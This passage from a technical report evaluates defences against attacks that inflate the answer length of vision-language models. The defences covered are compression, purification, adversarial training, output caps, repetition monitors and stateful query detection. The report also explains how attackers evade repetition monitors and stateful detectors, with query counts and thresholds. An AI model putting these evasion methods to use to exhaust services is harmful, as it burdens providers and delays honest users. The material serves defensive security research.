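A patch gives the defender a specific area to look for. *ChronoPatch* and Wang and colleagues both used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. On BLIP, the highlighted areas moved towards ChronoPatch's patches. Under VLMInferSlow, they spread across the whole image. A provider might therefore be able to find and cover a patch while leaving most of the image intact, but would have no clear area to cover if the perturbation were diffuse. The evidence for this is a few example images. A patch can also be very small and still work, as one covering 1 per cent of the image lengthened Qwen3-VL's answers by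 68.53 per cent.

### When compression costs more than the attack

Strong compression can change a clean image far more than an attack does. In tests by Wang and colleagues on Flamingo, JPEG compression caused an overall change in pixel values about eleven times as large as VLMInferSlow did. The compression lengthened BLIP's captions on MS-COCO by 29 per cent, shortened Flamingo's by 8 per cent and left Florence's unchanged.

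Suppose a service running BLIP compressed every image that heavily, and this removed VLMInferSlow's effect completely. Every answer would then be about 29 per cent longer than normal. Without compression, only the attacked answers would be longer, by 72 per cent. The defence would reduce the total number of tokens only if more than 40 per cent of requests were attacks.

The result would be different for a model whose clean answers barely change. On Qwen3-VL, the JPEG compression that *ChronoPatch* used as a control shortened clean answers by 1.6 per cent on MS-COCO and 6.1 per cent on ImageNet. A defender needs to measure this effect on its own model and images before switching on a filter, and check that the answers are still correct.

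### Cleaning or replacing the prompt

Ni and colleagues' prompt sanitisation collapses extra spaces, removes abnormal runs of symbols and deletes phrases that repeat back to back. It has little to remove from a JPPO prompt, because JPPO favours phrases that add new words.

Screening for harmful content does not help much either. The same researchers tested WildGuard, a model that detects harmful requests, on 2,000 JPPO prompts for each of two models. It rejected 1.2 per cent of the prompts for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3 per cent of those for BLIP-2, since asking for a description of a picture is harmless. It rejected no clean prompts, but it made clean requests take 24 per cent longer on Qwen2.5-VL and 21 per cent longer on BLIP-2.

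If a product writes its own prompt, an attacker can change only the image. On MS-COCO, estimated energy use under attacks optimised on the image alone was 26 to 68 per cent lower than under the full JPPO attack, depending on the model. Sanitisation reduced it by an average of 5.8 per cent. A fixed prompt suits a product that performs one task on each photograph, but not a general assistant, whose users need to ask their own questions.

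### Rebuilding the image

Diffusion purification tries to remove the attacker's perturbation from an uploaded image while preserving the picture. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The defender adds enough noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise.

It is hard to choose how much noise to add. A visible patch takes more noise to remove than a faint perturbation, and more noise destroys more of the picture. The diffusion model fills the gaps with plausible detail, which may be wrong. A changed digit on an invoice does harm, unlike a slightly different leaf in a landscape. Purification can also preserve the look of a picture without restoring the normal length of the answer, so a test has to measure both.

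Purification also takes computing time on every image. On Qwen2.5-VL, a JPPO request on MS-COCO took 19.4 seconds longer than a clean one. If 1 per cent of requests were attacks and purification stopped all of them, it would save an average of 0.19 seconds per request. A purifier that needed more GPU time than that for each image, on similar hardware, would use more computing than it saved. This is a demanding limit, though a provider might accept a slower purifier to keep long requests from delaying other users. JPEG compression takes much less computing time, which is one reason to try it first despite its modest results.

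### Training the image encoder

Retraining the image encoder avoids running another network on every request. In adversarial training, the defender repeatedly builds perturbed images and teaches the network to treat them like the originals. Researchers have made robust variants of CLIP, an image encoder that many VLMs use, in this way. One form of the training objective is:

minimise the average, over all images x, of the largest value of ‖E_new(x + δ) − E_old(x)‖² for any permitted perturbation δ

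E_old is the original encoder and E_new is the one being trained. The perturbation δ has a size limit, such as 8 out of 255 for each colour value. Training alternates between finding the perturbation that moves E_new's output furthest from E_old's output on the clean image and adjusting E_new to reduce that distance. Because E_new imitates E_old on clean images, the provider may be able to keep the rest of the VLM unchanged.

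If the language model received almost the same visual tokens with and without the perturbation, it would be unlikely to write a longer answer. But the tokens may have to match very closely. Wang and colleagues compared the CLIP features of clean and altered images on a scale where zero means the features point in the same direction. On MS-COCO, the difference was 0.43 for JPEG compression, 0.20 for random noise and only 0.03 for VLMInferSlow. Yet only VLMInferSlow lengthened Flamingo's captions, while compression and noise shortened them slightly.

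The direction of a change in the features therefore seems to matter more than its size. An encoder could pass a general test of feature stability and still let through the small change that delays the EOS token. The test may also miss changes in individual parts of the image that the language model processes separately. Robust classification or captioning is thus weak evidence of protection against efficiency attacks, so a provider would need to measure answer length under attack.

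The size limit leaves another gap, because an encoder trained against faint changes to every pixel may not resist large changes to a few pixels, such as those ChronoPatch makes.

### Training the model to end on time

A provider could also train the language model to stop sooner. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes several methods for text models. Unlikelihood training penalises a model for repeating tokens. Repetition Dropout randomly hides repeated words during training so that the model relies on them less. Another method builds a length budget into a reasoning model's reward, so the model learns to use fewer tokens.

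Most methods for shortening reasoning aim to reduce computation in ordinary use, and their success there doesn't show that they would work against an attacker. Training against repetition might help with LingoLoop, but it would do little against JPPO, because the answers JPPO induces almost never contain exact loops. The survey also cites work arguing that penalising repetition in training may not fully correct the underlying tendency to repeat.

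Some efficiency measures could help an attacker. Certainty-based routing saves tokens on easy images by having a multimodal model reason at length only when it is uncertain. But Verbose Images works partly by making the model less certain, so the same kind of perturbation might trigger the longer reasoning.

The more direct approach is to train on attacked images paired with answers of normal length. The training data would need to include a wide range of attacks. It would also need clean images that require long answers, because otherwise the model might learn to shorten its descriptions of any complicated picture.

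### A precedent from object detection

The closest worked example of adversarial training against slowdowns is in object detectors. A detector draws boxes around objects such as cars and people. It first proposes many overlapping boxes. A step called non-maximum suppression then compares them and discards the duplicates. A latency attack fills the picture with phantom boxes, so this step takes much longer.

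Underload (2025) trains the detector on attacked images, with extra attention to the background, where phantom boxes appear. The training also accounts for the speed of the target hardware. It reportedly raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* also describes adversarial training that focuses on the background as effective at restoring speed on such devices.

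The result shows that training can restore speed as well as accuracy, but much of the method depends on how detectors work. A box drawn around empty background is wrong, and labelled images can be used to identify such errors during training. But an extra sentence in a vision-language model's description may be accurate and useful, and an answer rarely has one correct length, so training has no equally clear error to correct.

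*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* explains that the time for non-maximum suppression can rise with roughly the square of the number of boxes, whereas text generation time rises in proportion to the number of decoding steps. Removing half the boxes could therefore cut suppression time by about three quarters, but removing half the extra tokens saves only about half the extra decoding time.

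Training examples are also much harder to build for text than for object detection. A detector proposes all its boxes in one pass, so the training can adjust their scores directly. The length of an answer depends on a long series of token choices, each affected by the ones before it. Even attackers with full access to the model use substitutes for length, such as the EOS token's probability before the answer starts. Ni and colleagues generate full answers to choose the final input, because the substitute may not predict the actual length accurately.

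By their figures, building a JPPO input for Qwen2.5-VL took about 3,355 seconds on average on one RTX 3090 GPU, and building a Verbose Images input took 4,814. At the JPPO rate, a single pass over 1,000 training images would take 39 days. A provider could use more GPUs and shorter attacks, but a model that learned to resist the shorter attacks might still fail against the full ones.

### What an integrator can do alone

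Besides filtering images, an integrator can sanitise a customer's text or, where the product allows, write the whole prompt itself. It could also run a purification model on its own hardware.

The integrator may also know better than the provider how much detail its product needs. A shop that identifies shoes can probably tolerate more blur than a firm that reads invoices. But the integrator does not control what the service does to the image afterwards, such as resizing it again, so it has to test the filter through the actual interface, with the model and settings it uses in production.

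Generally, only the provider can retrain the image encoder or the language model. An integrator that hosts an open-weight model itself can also retrain both, but it would need the data, the GPUs and a set of attacked images to test whether the training had worked.

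## Can an abnormally long answer be recognised and stopped?

A defence that acts during decoding monitors or limits the answer as the model generates it. It doesn't require knowledge of how the attacker altered the image, so one rule could in principle stop many different attacks. But the model will already have generated some of the extra tokens by the time the defence intervenes, and the defence may cut off a user who needed a long answer.

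### The output cap

The output cap is the simplest of these defences and the only one that guarantees a limit. The provider sets the cap, and an integrator can usually ask for a lower one.

Abnormally long answers are hard to recognise because normal answers also vary in length. The longer of the two captions that Wang and colleagues compare has 43 tokens, counting punctuation marks, so a cap would have to allow about that many for a model to write it in full. In the examples they print, VLMInferSlow lengthened a caption from 6 tokens to 39 on Flamingo, from 5 to 37 on GIT and from 6 to 21 on BLIP. All three attacked captions would fit under that cap, although they are 3.5 to 7.4 times as long as the clean ones.

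In the appendix to their paper on Verbose Images, Gao and colleagues add that users ask for answers of different lengths, from one sentence to a detailed description. An attack can make an answer longer without exceeding a limit that allows for both.

Ni and colleagues ran JPPO under six token caps to measure how much an attack gains from a looser cap. They apparently used BLIP-2, since the results at 512 tokens are identical to those for that model. On the same MS-COCO images, a clean request to BLIP-2 took 0.42 seconds and produced about eight words.

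| Output cap (tokens) | Attacked answer (words) | Latency (seconds) | Multiple of clean latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30.5 | 1.64 | 3.9 |
| 64 | 56.8 | 2.58 | 6.1 |
| 128 | 87.6 | 4.29 | 10.2 |
| 256 | 179.4 | 8.64 | 20.6 |
| 512 | 373.2 | 19.58 | 46.6 |
| 1,024 | 726.8 | 39.35 | 93.7 |

Above 128 tokens, each doubling of the cap on answer length roughly doubles the computing resources an attack uses up. This is surprising, because only 5.6 per cent of attacked answers in the main tests reached the 512-token cap, and raising a cap can lengthen only the answers that reach it. Even if all of those answers came from BLIP-2, they would make up 28 per cent of its answers, and letting them all run to 1,024 tokens would raise its average length by about 143 tokens. The average rose by 354 words, so the researchers probably rebuilt the attack for each cap. If so, an attacker who knows the cap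 can build an input that makes the answer use most of the allowed length.

A product that asks the same question about every image can set a much tighter cap on answer length than a general assistant can. With a fixed prompt, Qwen2.5-VL's clean answers to MS-COCO images averaged 80 words, with a standard deviation of 10 between images. A cap near 110 words, three standard deviations above the average, would limit an attack to about 1.4 times the normal length. Without a cap, JPPO reached 5.5 times the normal length. MiniGPT-4's clean answers averaged 53 words with a standard deviation of 37, so the same calculation gives a cap of 164 words, which lets an attack triple the length. Both caps would need to be slightly higher in practice, because Ni and colleagues averaged three answers per image before calculating the spread, and single answers vary more.

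### Measuring repetition

A monitor that looks for loops needs a number for how repetitive a text is. A common choice counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens:

rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams / total number of n-grams)

The phrase "a red bus on the road", written three times in a row, has 18 words and therefore 15 sequences of four words. Only six of these are distinct, so rep-4 = 1 − 6/15 = 0.6, or 60 per cent. Written once, the phrase has three four-word sequences, all distinct, so rep-4 is zero.

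A monitor usually computes this over a sliding window of recent tokens, so that a normal opening doesn't hide a later loop. *ChronoPatch* describes a rule that ends an answer when rep-4 reaches 30 per cent in a window of 128 tokens. A window that size contains 125 four-token sequences, so about 38 of them must be copies. If each word of the bus phrase were one token, the rule would stop the loop after about eight repetitions.

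Longer loops are harder to detect. If a model repeats a passage of p tokens with no repetition inside it, a full window contains p distinct sequences and rep-4 is 1 − p/125, which falls below 30 per cent once p exceeds 87. A model repeating a 100-token passage of this kind would never trigger the rule, and a wider window would detect the loop only after the model had generated more tokens.

### Discouraging repetition

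Before the model chooses each token, a repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, usually by dividing a positive score by a number r and multiplying a negative score by r. With r = 1.2, a used token with a score of 6 drops to 5, which cuts its odds relative to an unused token by a factor of about 2.7. The EOS token normally hasn't appeared yet, so it becomes more likely relative to the tokens that have. The penalty can therefore break a loop and also make the answer more likely to end.

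*ChronoPatch* tested this penalty on 100 pairs of clean and attacked images for each of two models. The penalty cut the average length of attacked answers by 45.40 per cent on Qwen3-VL and 66.27 per cent on InternVL3, more than any of the image filters achieved against the same attack on Qwen3-VL. In the paper's main results, Qwen3-VL's attacked answers averaged 938 tokens. If the average was the same in this test, the penalty would have shortened them to about 512 tokens, compared with about 403 for clean answers.

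The penalty also changed 94 of the 100 clean answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3. On average, clean answers became 3.91 per cent shorter on Qwen3-VL and 7.00 per cent longer on InternVL3. The test measured only length, so the changed answers may be just as good. But a penalty that is harmless in image captioning could cause errors in invoice reading, where copying a number correctly can require repeating a digit several times.

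Longer clean answers also cost money. InternVL3's clean answers averaged about 244 tokens in the main results, so a 7 per cent increase adds about 17 tokens to each. Even if attacked answers would otherwise average 1,022 tokens, as in the main tests, the penalty would save tokens overall only if more than about 2.5 per cent of requests were attacks.

Changing how the model chooses tokens is a less reliable remedy. Ni and colleagues found that Verbose Images made BLIP-2 produce 304 words with greedy decoding and 212 with nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most probable tokens. The shorter answers took longer, however, with latency rising from 10.1 to 12.1 seconds. Beam search, which develops several candidate answers in parallel, produced 420 words in 16.3 seconds. The decoding method made little difference to VLMInferSlow on Flamingo, where Wang and colleagues measured length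 increases of 113 to 130 per cent across four methods.

### Stopping repetitive answers

Early stopping ends an answer if a monitor flags it as abnormal, without changing how the model chooses tokens. Its main advantage over a penalty is that clean answers that don't trigger the monitor stay unchanged.

On the same 100 pairs per model, the 128-token rule in *ChronoPatch* cut the average length of attacked answers by 26.77 per cent on Qwen3-VL and 36.02 per cent on InternVL3. It stopped 29 attacked answers on Qwen3-VL and 26 on InternVL3. The rest, more than 70 on each model, continued until they ended on their own or reached the cap.

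On Qwen3-VL, the rule stopped 29 answers and cut output length by 26.77 per cent, so each stopped answer lost, on average, about 92 per cent of the average attacked length. The rule worked well on the answers it recognised, and stopping those loops sooner would save little more, but it missed most of the attacked answers.

The InternVL3 result suggests that the attack was weaker in this test than in the main one. The rule stopped 26 answers and reduced the average length by 36.02 per cent, so each stopped answer must have lost, on average, about 1.39 times the average attacked length. The main tests capped answers at 1,024 tokens. If the same cap applied here, no answer could lose more than that, so the average attacked answer was at most about 740 tokens long, well below the 1,022 in the main results. The answers in the main results were also highly repetitive, with a rep-4 of 66 per cent,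 so the rule might stop more answers when the attack is at full strength.

The test may also overstate how well the rule works in practice. It used the two models whose attacked answers repeated themselves most. LLaVA's attacked answers had an average rep-4 of only 2.93 per cent, so they would rarely reach a threshold of 30 per cent. The researchers did not report how many clean answers the rule cut short. InternVL3's clean answers had an average rep-4 of 8.07 per cent, and some could be far above that.

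Even with a more sensitive measure of repetition, a provider has to set the threshold separately for each model, and probably for each task. The attack raised LLaVA's rep-2, which measures repeated pairs, from 6.49 to 14.67 per cent, but InternVL3's clean answers had a rep-2 of 13.66 per cent. A threshold low enough to catch a typical attack on LLaVA would therefore come close to flagging a typical clean answer from InternVL3.

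### A repetition rule that missed a loop attack

Ni and colleagues tested a different early-stopping rule on five models and four attacks. The rule reduced length, latency and estimated energy by an average of 10.81 per cent for Verbose Images, 8.30 per cent for NICGSlowDown, 5.66 per cent for LingoLoop and 3.66 per cent for JPPO. The low figure for JPPO is unsurprising because that attack rarely causes loops. However, the rule also helped less against LingoLoop, which is designed to cause loops, than against Verbose Images and NICGSlowDown, which are not.

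Early stopping's shortfall is clearest on Qwen2.5-VL. With greedy decoding, LingoLoop made the model's average answer about six times as long, so ending every answer at its normal length would remove about 84 per cent of the tokens. In the defence test, which used random sampling, early stopping reduced the model's resource use under LingoLoop by 2.04 per cent.

The researchers give no reason for this, but their description of the rule suggests one. During generation, it tracks three quantities, all based on words:

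- the novelty ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the number of words so far, with a threshold of 0.20;
- the repeated-word ratio, which is 1 minus the novelty ratio, with a threshold of 0.55;
- the largest number of times that any group of one to four words occurs back to back, with a threshold of 3.

Because the two ratios add up to 1, a repeated-word ratio of 0.55 is the same as a novelty ratio of 0.45. If meeting any one threshold were enough, the rule would stop any answer in which fewer than 45 per cent of the words were distinct, and the novelty threshold of 0.20 would be redundant. Ordinary long prose can come close to 45 per cent, because words such as "the" and "is" recur often, so the rule would probably have stopped many of JPPO's answers. The small savings fit better with a rule that requires all three conditions.

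The third condition in such a rule can miss longer repeated phrases. If the model writes the same ten-word sentence over and over, no group of four words or fewer occurs three times in a row, so the condition is never met. The novelty ratio also responds slowly because it covers the whole answer. If a normal opening of 80 words contains 50 distinct words and the model then repeats only those, the ratio doesn't fall to 0.20 until the answer is 250 words long.

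Random sampling may have contributed as well. It can break an exact loop or vary the wording between repetitions, so that the answer is long and repetitive but contains few exact copies. Rerunning LingoLoop with the same rule and greedy decoding would show how much this matters, as would applying the rule to saved answers and recording which condition failed.

Part of JPPO's small reduction may also be measurement error. Early stopping reduced its answer length by 2.55 per cent and its latency by 2.63 per cent, but its estimated energy by 5.81 per cent. Since estimated energy is power times latency, the power readings must have been about 3 per cent lower with early stopping, and there is no clear reason why stopping a few answers sooner would lower power. The saving in computation is therefore probably nearer 2.6 per cent than 3.66 per cent, the average of the three reductions.

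In another test by Ni and colleagues, early stopping shortened delays so little that other users would hardly notice, even though every request queued on a crowded server benefits when one ahead of it ends sooner. They mixed JPPO requests with legitimate ones on a server that already limited each user's request rate, and measured the time within which 95 per cent of the legitimate requests finished. With BLIP-2 and MS-COCO images, the attack made this time 80.7 times as long as normal without early stopping and 72.5 times as long with it. On Qwen2.5-VL, early stopping reduced the multiple from 13.1 to 12.4.

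### Long answers that don't repeat themselves

JPPO evades a repetition monitor because the answers it induces mostly restate the same points in new words. Ni and colleagues calculated the share of distinct tokens in a sliding window of 32 tokens. In the attacked models' answers, this share averaged between 0.52 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.77 on BLIP-2, or about 17 to 25 distinct tokens per window. A repeating ten-token loop would contain at most ten distinct tokens per window, a share of 0.31.

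Clean answers had higher novelty ratios than attacked ones, so novelty helps to distinguish them, but the threshold would need to be much closer to the ratios of normal writing. Some clean answers also have low novelty. For example, a price list read from a photograph repeats the same currency and units on every line.

A monitor could compare the meaning of sentences instead of their words. For example, it might use a small language model to turn each sentence into a vector, and stop the answer when several new sentences in a row have vectors close to those of earlier ones. This method is suited to detecting JPPO, whose answers scored much higher for redundancy than clean ones. But it would add computing time to every answer, and its benefit against efficiency attacks on VLMs is unproven.

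A monitor that checks only the displayed text misses hidden special tokens. Ni and colleagues' rule counts words, so it might miss these tokens even when the provider runs it. Running the monitor on the raw tokens inside the decoding loop solves this, because a long run of special tokens is easy to see there. Reasoning that the user never sees also needs to be monitored this way, though long reasoning may be legitimate.

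An integrator can monitor only what the service returns. If the service sends the answer in pieces as the model generates it, the integrator can check each piece and close the connection when the text becomes too long or repetitive. This saves money only if the provider then stops generating and charging. If the service sends the answer only when it is complete, the integrator can detect the attack only after incurring the charge for the full answer.

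A response-only attacker may also learn to avoid a monitor without knowing that it exists. If early stopping is active while ChronoPatch searches for the images with the longest answers, it cuts looping answers short, so the attacker discards those images and keeps the ones whose long answers the monitor misses. The tests in *ChronoPatch* used fixed attack images built without the defences, so they do not measure this effect.

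### Methods from text-only models

Researchers have encountered the same problem in text-only language models. Their methods could in principle apply to VLMs, because a VLM generates its answer with the same kind of language model.

PD3F, a defence framework for text models, ends excessive answers by amplifying the EOS token. Adding a fixed amount b to that token's score at each decoding step multiplies its odds by e^b. In an invented example, an attack lowers the EOS token's probability to 0.0001 at every step, so an answer generated by random sampling would run for 10,000 tokens on average. Adding 5 to the score multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises the probability to about 0.015, so the answer would end after another 68 tokens on average.

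Raising the probability of the EOS token works whether the extra text is a loop or a fluent description, an advantage over repetition rules. However, it is hard to decide when the increase should begin. If it applies from the first token, it shortens legitimate answers too. If it begins only after a certain length, it works like a soft output cap and has the same problem with natural variation in answer length. A soft cap may still be better for the user than a hard cap, which can cut the answer off in the middle of a word. Because the EOS token is much more likely after punctuation, a moderate increase would tend to end the answer at the end of a sentence.

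The effect is less gradual with greedy decoding, because the model selects the EOS token only when it has the highest score. A small increase in that score may therefore have no effect for hundreds of steps. The method requires access to the scores during decoding, which a provider has but an integrator normally lacks. PD3F's published tests are on text models, so its effect on image-based attacks is unknown.

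RecurrentDetector uses a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it writes, to detect when the model is stuck in a loop. A model that repeats itself tends to produce similar activations on each repetition. The detector is a classifier trained on activations to distinguish looping from normal generation. It checks them during decoding and raises an alarm when they resemble those of a loop, so that the provider can stop the answer.

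A detector like RecurrentDetector could catch loops that are too long for a 128-token window or whose wording varies slightly. Fu and colleagues' measurements of hidden states under LingoLoop give some reason to expect a similar signal in VLMs. But RecurrentDetector was developed and tested on text models, and a VLM provider would have to collect examples and train a new classifier for its own model. The detector would probably not help against JPPO, because the answers this attack induces seldom loop. An integrator could use the detector only by hosting an open-weight model itself.

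The paper that introduced the RE-CITE attack on VLMs proposes a frequency penalty, which some interfaces also offer as a setting. Unlike the repetition penalty described above, it grows each time a token appears:

new score = old score − α × number of times the token has appeared

With α = 0.5, a word used ten times loses 5 from its score, and a word used twenty times loses 10. A loop therefore becomes harder to sustain with every round. The penalty also makes long legitimate answers harder to sustain, because it lowers the scores of common words such as "the" the most, and a large α eventually forces the model into unusual wording. The provider can apply the penalty without access to the hidden states, and an integrator can apply it where the interface allows. *ChronoPatch* tested the simpler repetition penalty, not this one, so its results for VLMs are only an indirect guide.

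An operator could cap each answer using a length predicted from the request, without judging the answer's text. Serving systems for text models sometimes make such predictions to group requests whose answers are likely to be similar in length. To set the caps, the operator would record past requests and the lengths of their answers, train a small model to predict length from the request, and stop any answer that exceeded the prediction by a chosen margin. An integrator could do this with its own usage records, since it requires no access to the VLM's internals.

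A predictor of a VLM's answer length can use the image or rely on the prompt alone. If it uses the image, the attacker may be able to fool it too, especially if it shares an image encoder with the target. If it uses only the prompt, altered pixels can't affect it, but it will miss real differences between pictures. Zhan and colleagues found that InternVL3-1B took 44 per cent longer to decode its answers for busy scenes than for simple ones, so a predictor that ignored the image would have to allow a margin of at least that much.

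Counting the words in the prompt is not enough to predict the answer's length either. When Ni and colleagues replaced the normal prompt with a neutral instruction of up to 200 words, BLIP-2's answers to MS-COCO images grew from 8 words to 22, but InstructBLIP's shrank from 50 to 45. The predictor would have to learn how the prompt's meaning affects the answer's length. An attacker who controls the prompt could then ask for a long description, and the predictor would correctly allow one. A predictor is therefore most promising for products that write their own prompts, though a record of normal answer lengths may work as well there.

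## Can attackers be detected while they are still searching for a working image?

The defences described so far assess each request separately. A provider can also detect attacks by comparing requests, because an attacker who cannot see inside the model usually has to submit many versions of an image before finding one that works. If the provider recognises the series before then, it can interrupt the search.

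### Why a search leaves a trace

An attacker with the model's weights can calculate on their own computer how each pixel affects the probability of the EOS token, so the provider sees only the finished image. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the weights and has to learn by trial, repeatedly changing the image slightly, submitting it, and checking whether the answer gets longer. Comparing two answers is informative only if the images are nearly the same, so the provider receives a long run of near-duplicates that could reveal the search.

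Looking for near-duplicates requires only the uploaded images, not access to the model's internals, so an integrator can do it too, at least for its own customers.

### Counting the queries

Wang and colleagues run VLMInferSlow for 500 rounds per image. Each round tests five random noise patterns, once added to the current image and once subtracted from it, which takes ten queries. One finished image therefore takes 5,000 queries. They acknowledge that this limits the attack where a service restricts how many requests a user can make in a given time.

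ChronoPatch can need far fewer. The table shows its results on four sizes of Qwen3-VL. A search counts as successful once an answer reaches the output cap.

| Model size (parameters) | Average queries to reach the cap | Success within 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 312 | 92.32% |
| 4 billion | 461 | 82.41% |
| 8 billion | 794 | 68.59% |
| 32 billion | 1,093 | 35.60% |

In another test of the 8-billion-parameter model, *ChronoPatch* reports an average of 961 queries, with 95.8 per cent of images reaching the cap. That average probably leaves out failed searches, because a search can run to 50,000 queries. If the 4.2 per cent that failed had all run that long, they alone would have pushed the average above 2,100.

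Searches take much longer on models whose answers rarely reach the cap. Stopping after 20,000 queries on LLaVA kept only about 92 per cent of the final gain in answer length, and stopping after 40,000 on BLIP kept only about 91 per cent. The paper also reports 93 per cent after 30,000 queries for Qwen3-VL, which is hard to reconcile with average query counts below 1,000.

The optional stage that makes the patch fainter can take another 6,400 queries or more, though the attacks on commercial services used a total of at most 500 on each service.

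The search also uses tokens. Qwen3-VL's clean answers averaged about 403 tokens, so 794 queries would produce at least 320,000. The finished image adds about 535 tokens to each answer, so an attacker would have to submit it about 600 times before the extra tokens exceeded those used in the search. Unless the service is metered, the search itself burdens the provider. *ChronoPatch* notes that attackers may be able to reuse a finished image as long as the target's conditions stay the same, so stopping the search before it succeeds is more valuable.

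### Comparing each image with earlier ones

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a defence that is "stateful" because it remembers past queries, and that looks for searches of this kind among them. It was meant to protect image classifiers, which return a label such as "dog", against attackers who wanted a wrong label.

Their detector keeps a separate history for each account and works in four steps:

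1. A small neural network converts each new image into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar-looking pictures similar numbers, even after a rotation, a shift or a change in brightness.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar images in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector reports a search. The threshold is set so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary training images would trigger an alarm.
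4. The provider clears the history and can close the account.

The researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs. They let each attack continue after an alarm to count how many accounts an attacker would use up. One attack took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 alarms, while another took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both triggered about one alarm every 51 queries, which is the highest possible rate because the detector needs 50 earlier images for its comparison.

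At the same rate, VLMInferSlow's 5,000 queries would use up 98 accounts, ChronoPatch's 794 would use up 15, and a 500-query search would use up nine. Closing accounts is therefore a weaker deterrent against ChronoPatch, especially if accounts are free to open.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) handles attackers with multiple accounts by comparing each image with recent uploads from every user. It rounds the pixel values coarsely and slides a short window along the rows of the image. It turns the contents of each window into a hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same contents. The 50 highest hashes form the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them appear in an earlier image's fingerprint, Blacklight rejects the query. A secret value mixed into the hashes prevents attackers from computing fingerprints themselves.

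In tests of five attacks on four image-classification tasks, Blacklight usually raised its first alarm within two to seven queries, though it needed 19 to 48 for one slower-moving attack. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Rejecting a query is also a milder response to a false alarm than closing an account.

### Would it recognise an efficiency attack?

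All of these experiments used classifiers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the use of stateful detection against attackers who copy a model, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) applies it to attackers who repurpose a model for a different task. None of this work tests a VLM or an efficiency attack. Wang and colleagues tested other defences, as did *ChronoPatch*, but neither ran a stateful detector during the search.

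The published settings suggest that ChronoPatch's queries would be easy to match in such a test, because its patches cover at most 5 per cent of the image. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, one square patch of that size would affect about 7 per cent of Blacklight's windows. Two queries with patches in different places would still share roughly 43 of their 50 hashes, well above the threshold of 25. Several smaller patches would affect more windows, but probably not enough to avoid a match.

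VLMInferSlow could be much harder to detect because it changes every pixel. The noise in its test queries has a standard deviation of 0.1, apparently on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is about 25 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Blacklight rounds pixel values to steps of 50, so noise of that size would move about 40 per cent of them to a different level. For large images, Blacklight hashes windows of 50 values, and changing any one value changes the window's hash. Two queries from the same search would therefore share almost no hashes.

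Li and colleagues tested attackers who add noise to hide their queries. On CIFAR-10, none of the five attacks succeeded once the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.05, because the noise also ruined the search. VLMInferSlow succeeds with twice as much noise, so a defender can't assume that noise strong enough to hide the search would also ruin it.

A provider could shrink the image before computing the fingerprint. Averaging each block of 8 by 8 pixels would reduce independent noise to about an eighth of its strength. But smaller images contain less detail, so more unrelated pictures would match. A neural encoder like the one Chen and colleagues used might also cope better with noise, since its training included noisy images. Both options need testing on real VLM traffic.

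### Attackers who expect the detector

Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector, using a method they called query blinding. The attacker disguises each query, for example by changing its brightness, and hopes that the model's answer still reveals how it would have answered the undisguised image. Their most effective version used a neural network to create the disguises. It succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts and reduced the average number of alarms to 97, so an attacker would still have needed about 97 accounts.

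Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found a more serious weakness. An attacker whose query is rejected or whose account is closed learns that two images were too similar. From these responses, the attacker can work out how different the queries have to be and adjust the rest of the search. Adapting the best attacks in this way raised their success rate from close to zero to almost 100 per cent against four stateful defences, including Blacklight and Chen and colleagues' detector. The attacks also succeeded at a high rate against several modified defences.

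The result may not carry over fully to efficiency attacks. An answer's length can vary for many reasons, and queries that differ more from one another may give the attacker a noisier signal. But the same weakness exists wherever the attacker can tell that the detector has reacted, so Blacklight's original results are poor evidence of protection against an attacker who expects the detector.

A provider can make its reaction less obvious. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, to obscure which query triggered the alarm. For an efficiency attack, the provider could also answer suspicious near-duplicates under a low output cap. The attacker would then learn little about which image produces the longest answer, and each query would use less compute. Honest users would still get an answer, though perhaps a truncated one. The attacker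 might notice that several answers stopped at the same length, so this measure also needs testing against attackers who expect it.

Later detection methods use more than comparisons between individual pairs of images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing one pair at a time produces false alarms and lets an attacker stay just outside a fixed threshold. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) also uses patterns in the results of successive queries, because an attack's results tend to be related over time.

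Answer length is the obvious result to track for an efficiency attack. ChronoPatch builds each round of candidates from the images with the longest answers, so lengths should tend to rise from round to round. A provider could look for a group of similar images whose answers keep getting longer. An early stop or a low length cap would hide some of this rise, so the provider would also need to record how often those defences cut answers short.

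### Honest users who send similar images

VLM users often have good reasons to send nearly identical images. Consecutive video frames may differ by only a few pixels. Someone photographing a broken appliance may take several shots from the same angle, and an application may resend a photograph with every follow-up question. The tests on classifiers used collections of mostly unrelated images, so the low false-alarm rates they measured don't apply to this kind of traffic.

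Unrelated images can also match, and a false-alarm rate of just 0.1 per cent means 1,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million images a day. Images with large uniform areas are particularly likely to match. Li and colleagues used longer windows for handwritten digits because of their black backgrounds, and scanned invoices with white margins could cause the same problem.

The detector could ignore exact copies, since an attacker who is still searching has to change the image. This would solve the problem of follow-up questions but not help with video. It would also let an attacker reuse a finished image without raising an alarm. To deal with reuse, a provider could keep a separate list of images that have produced abnormally long answers and limit the output when one is submitted again.

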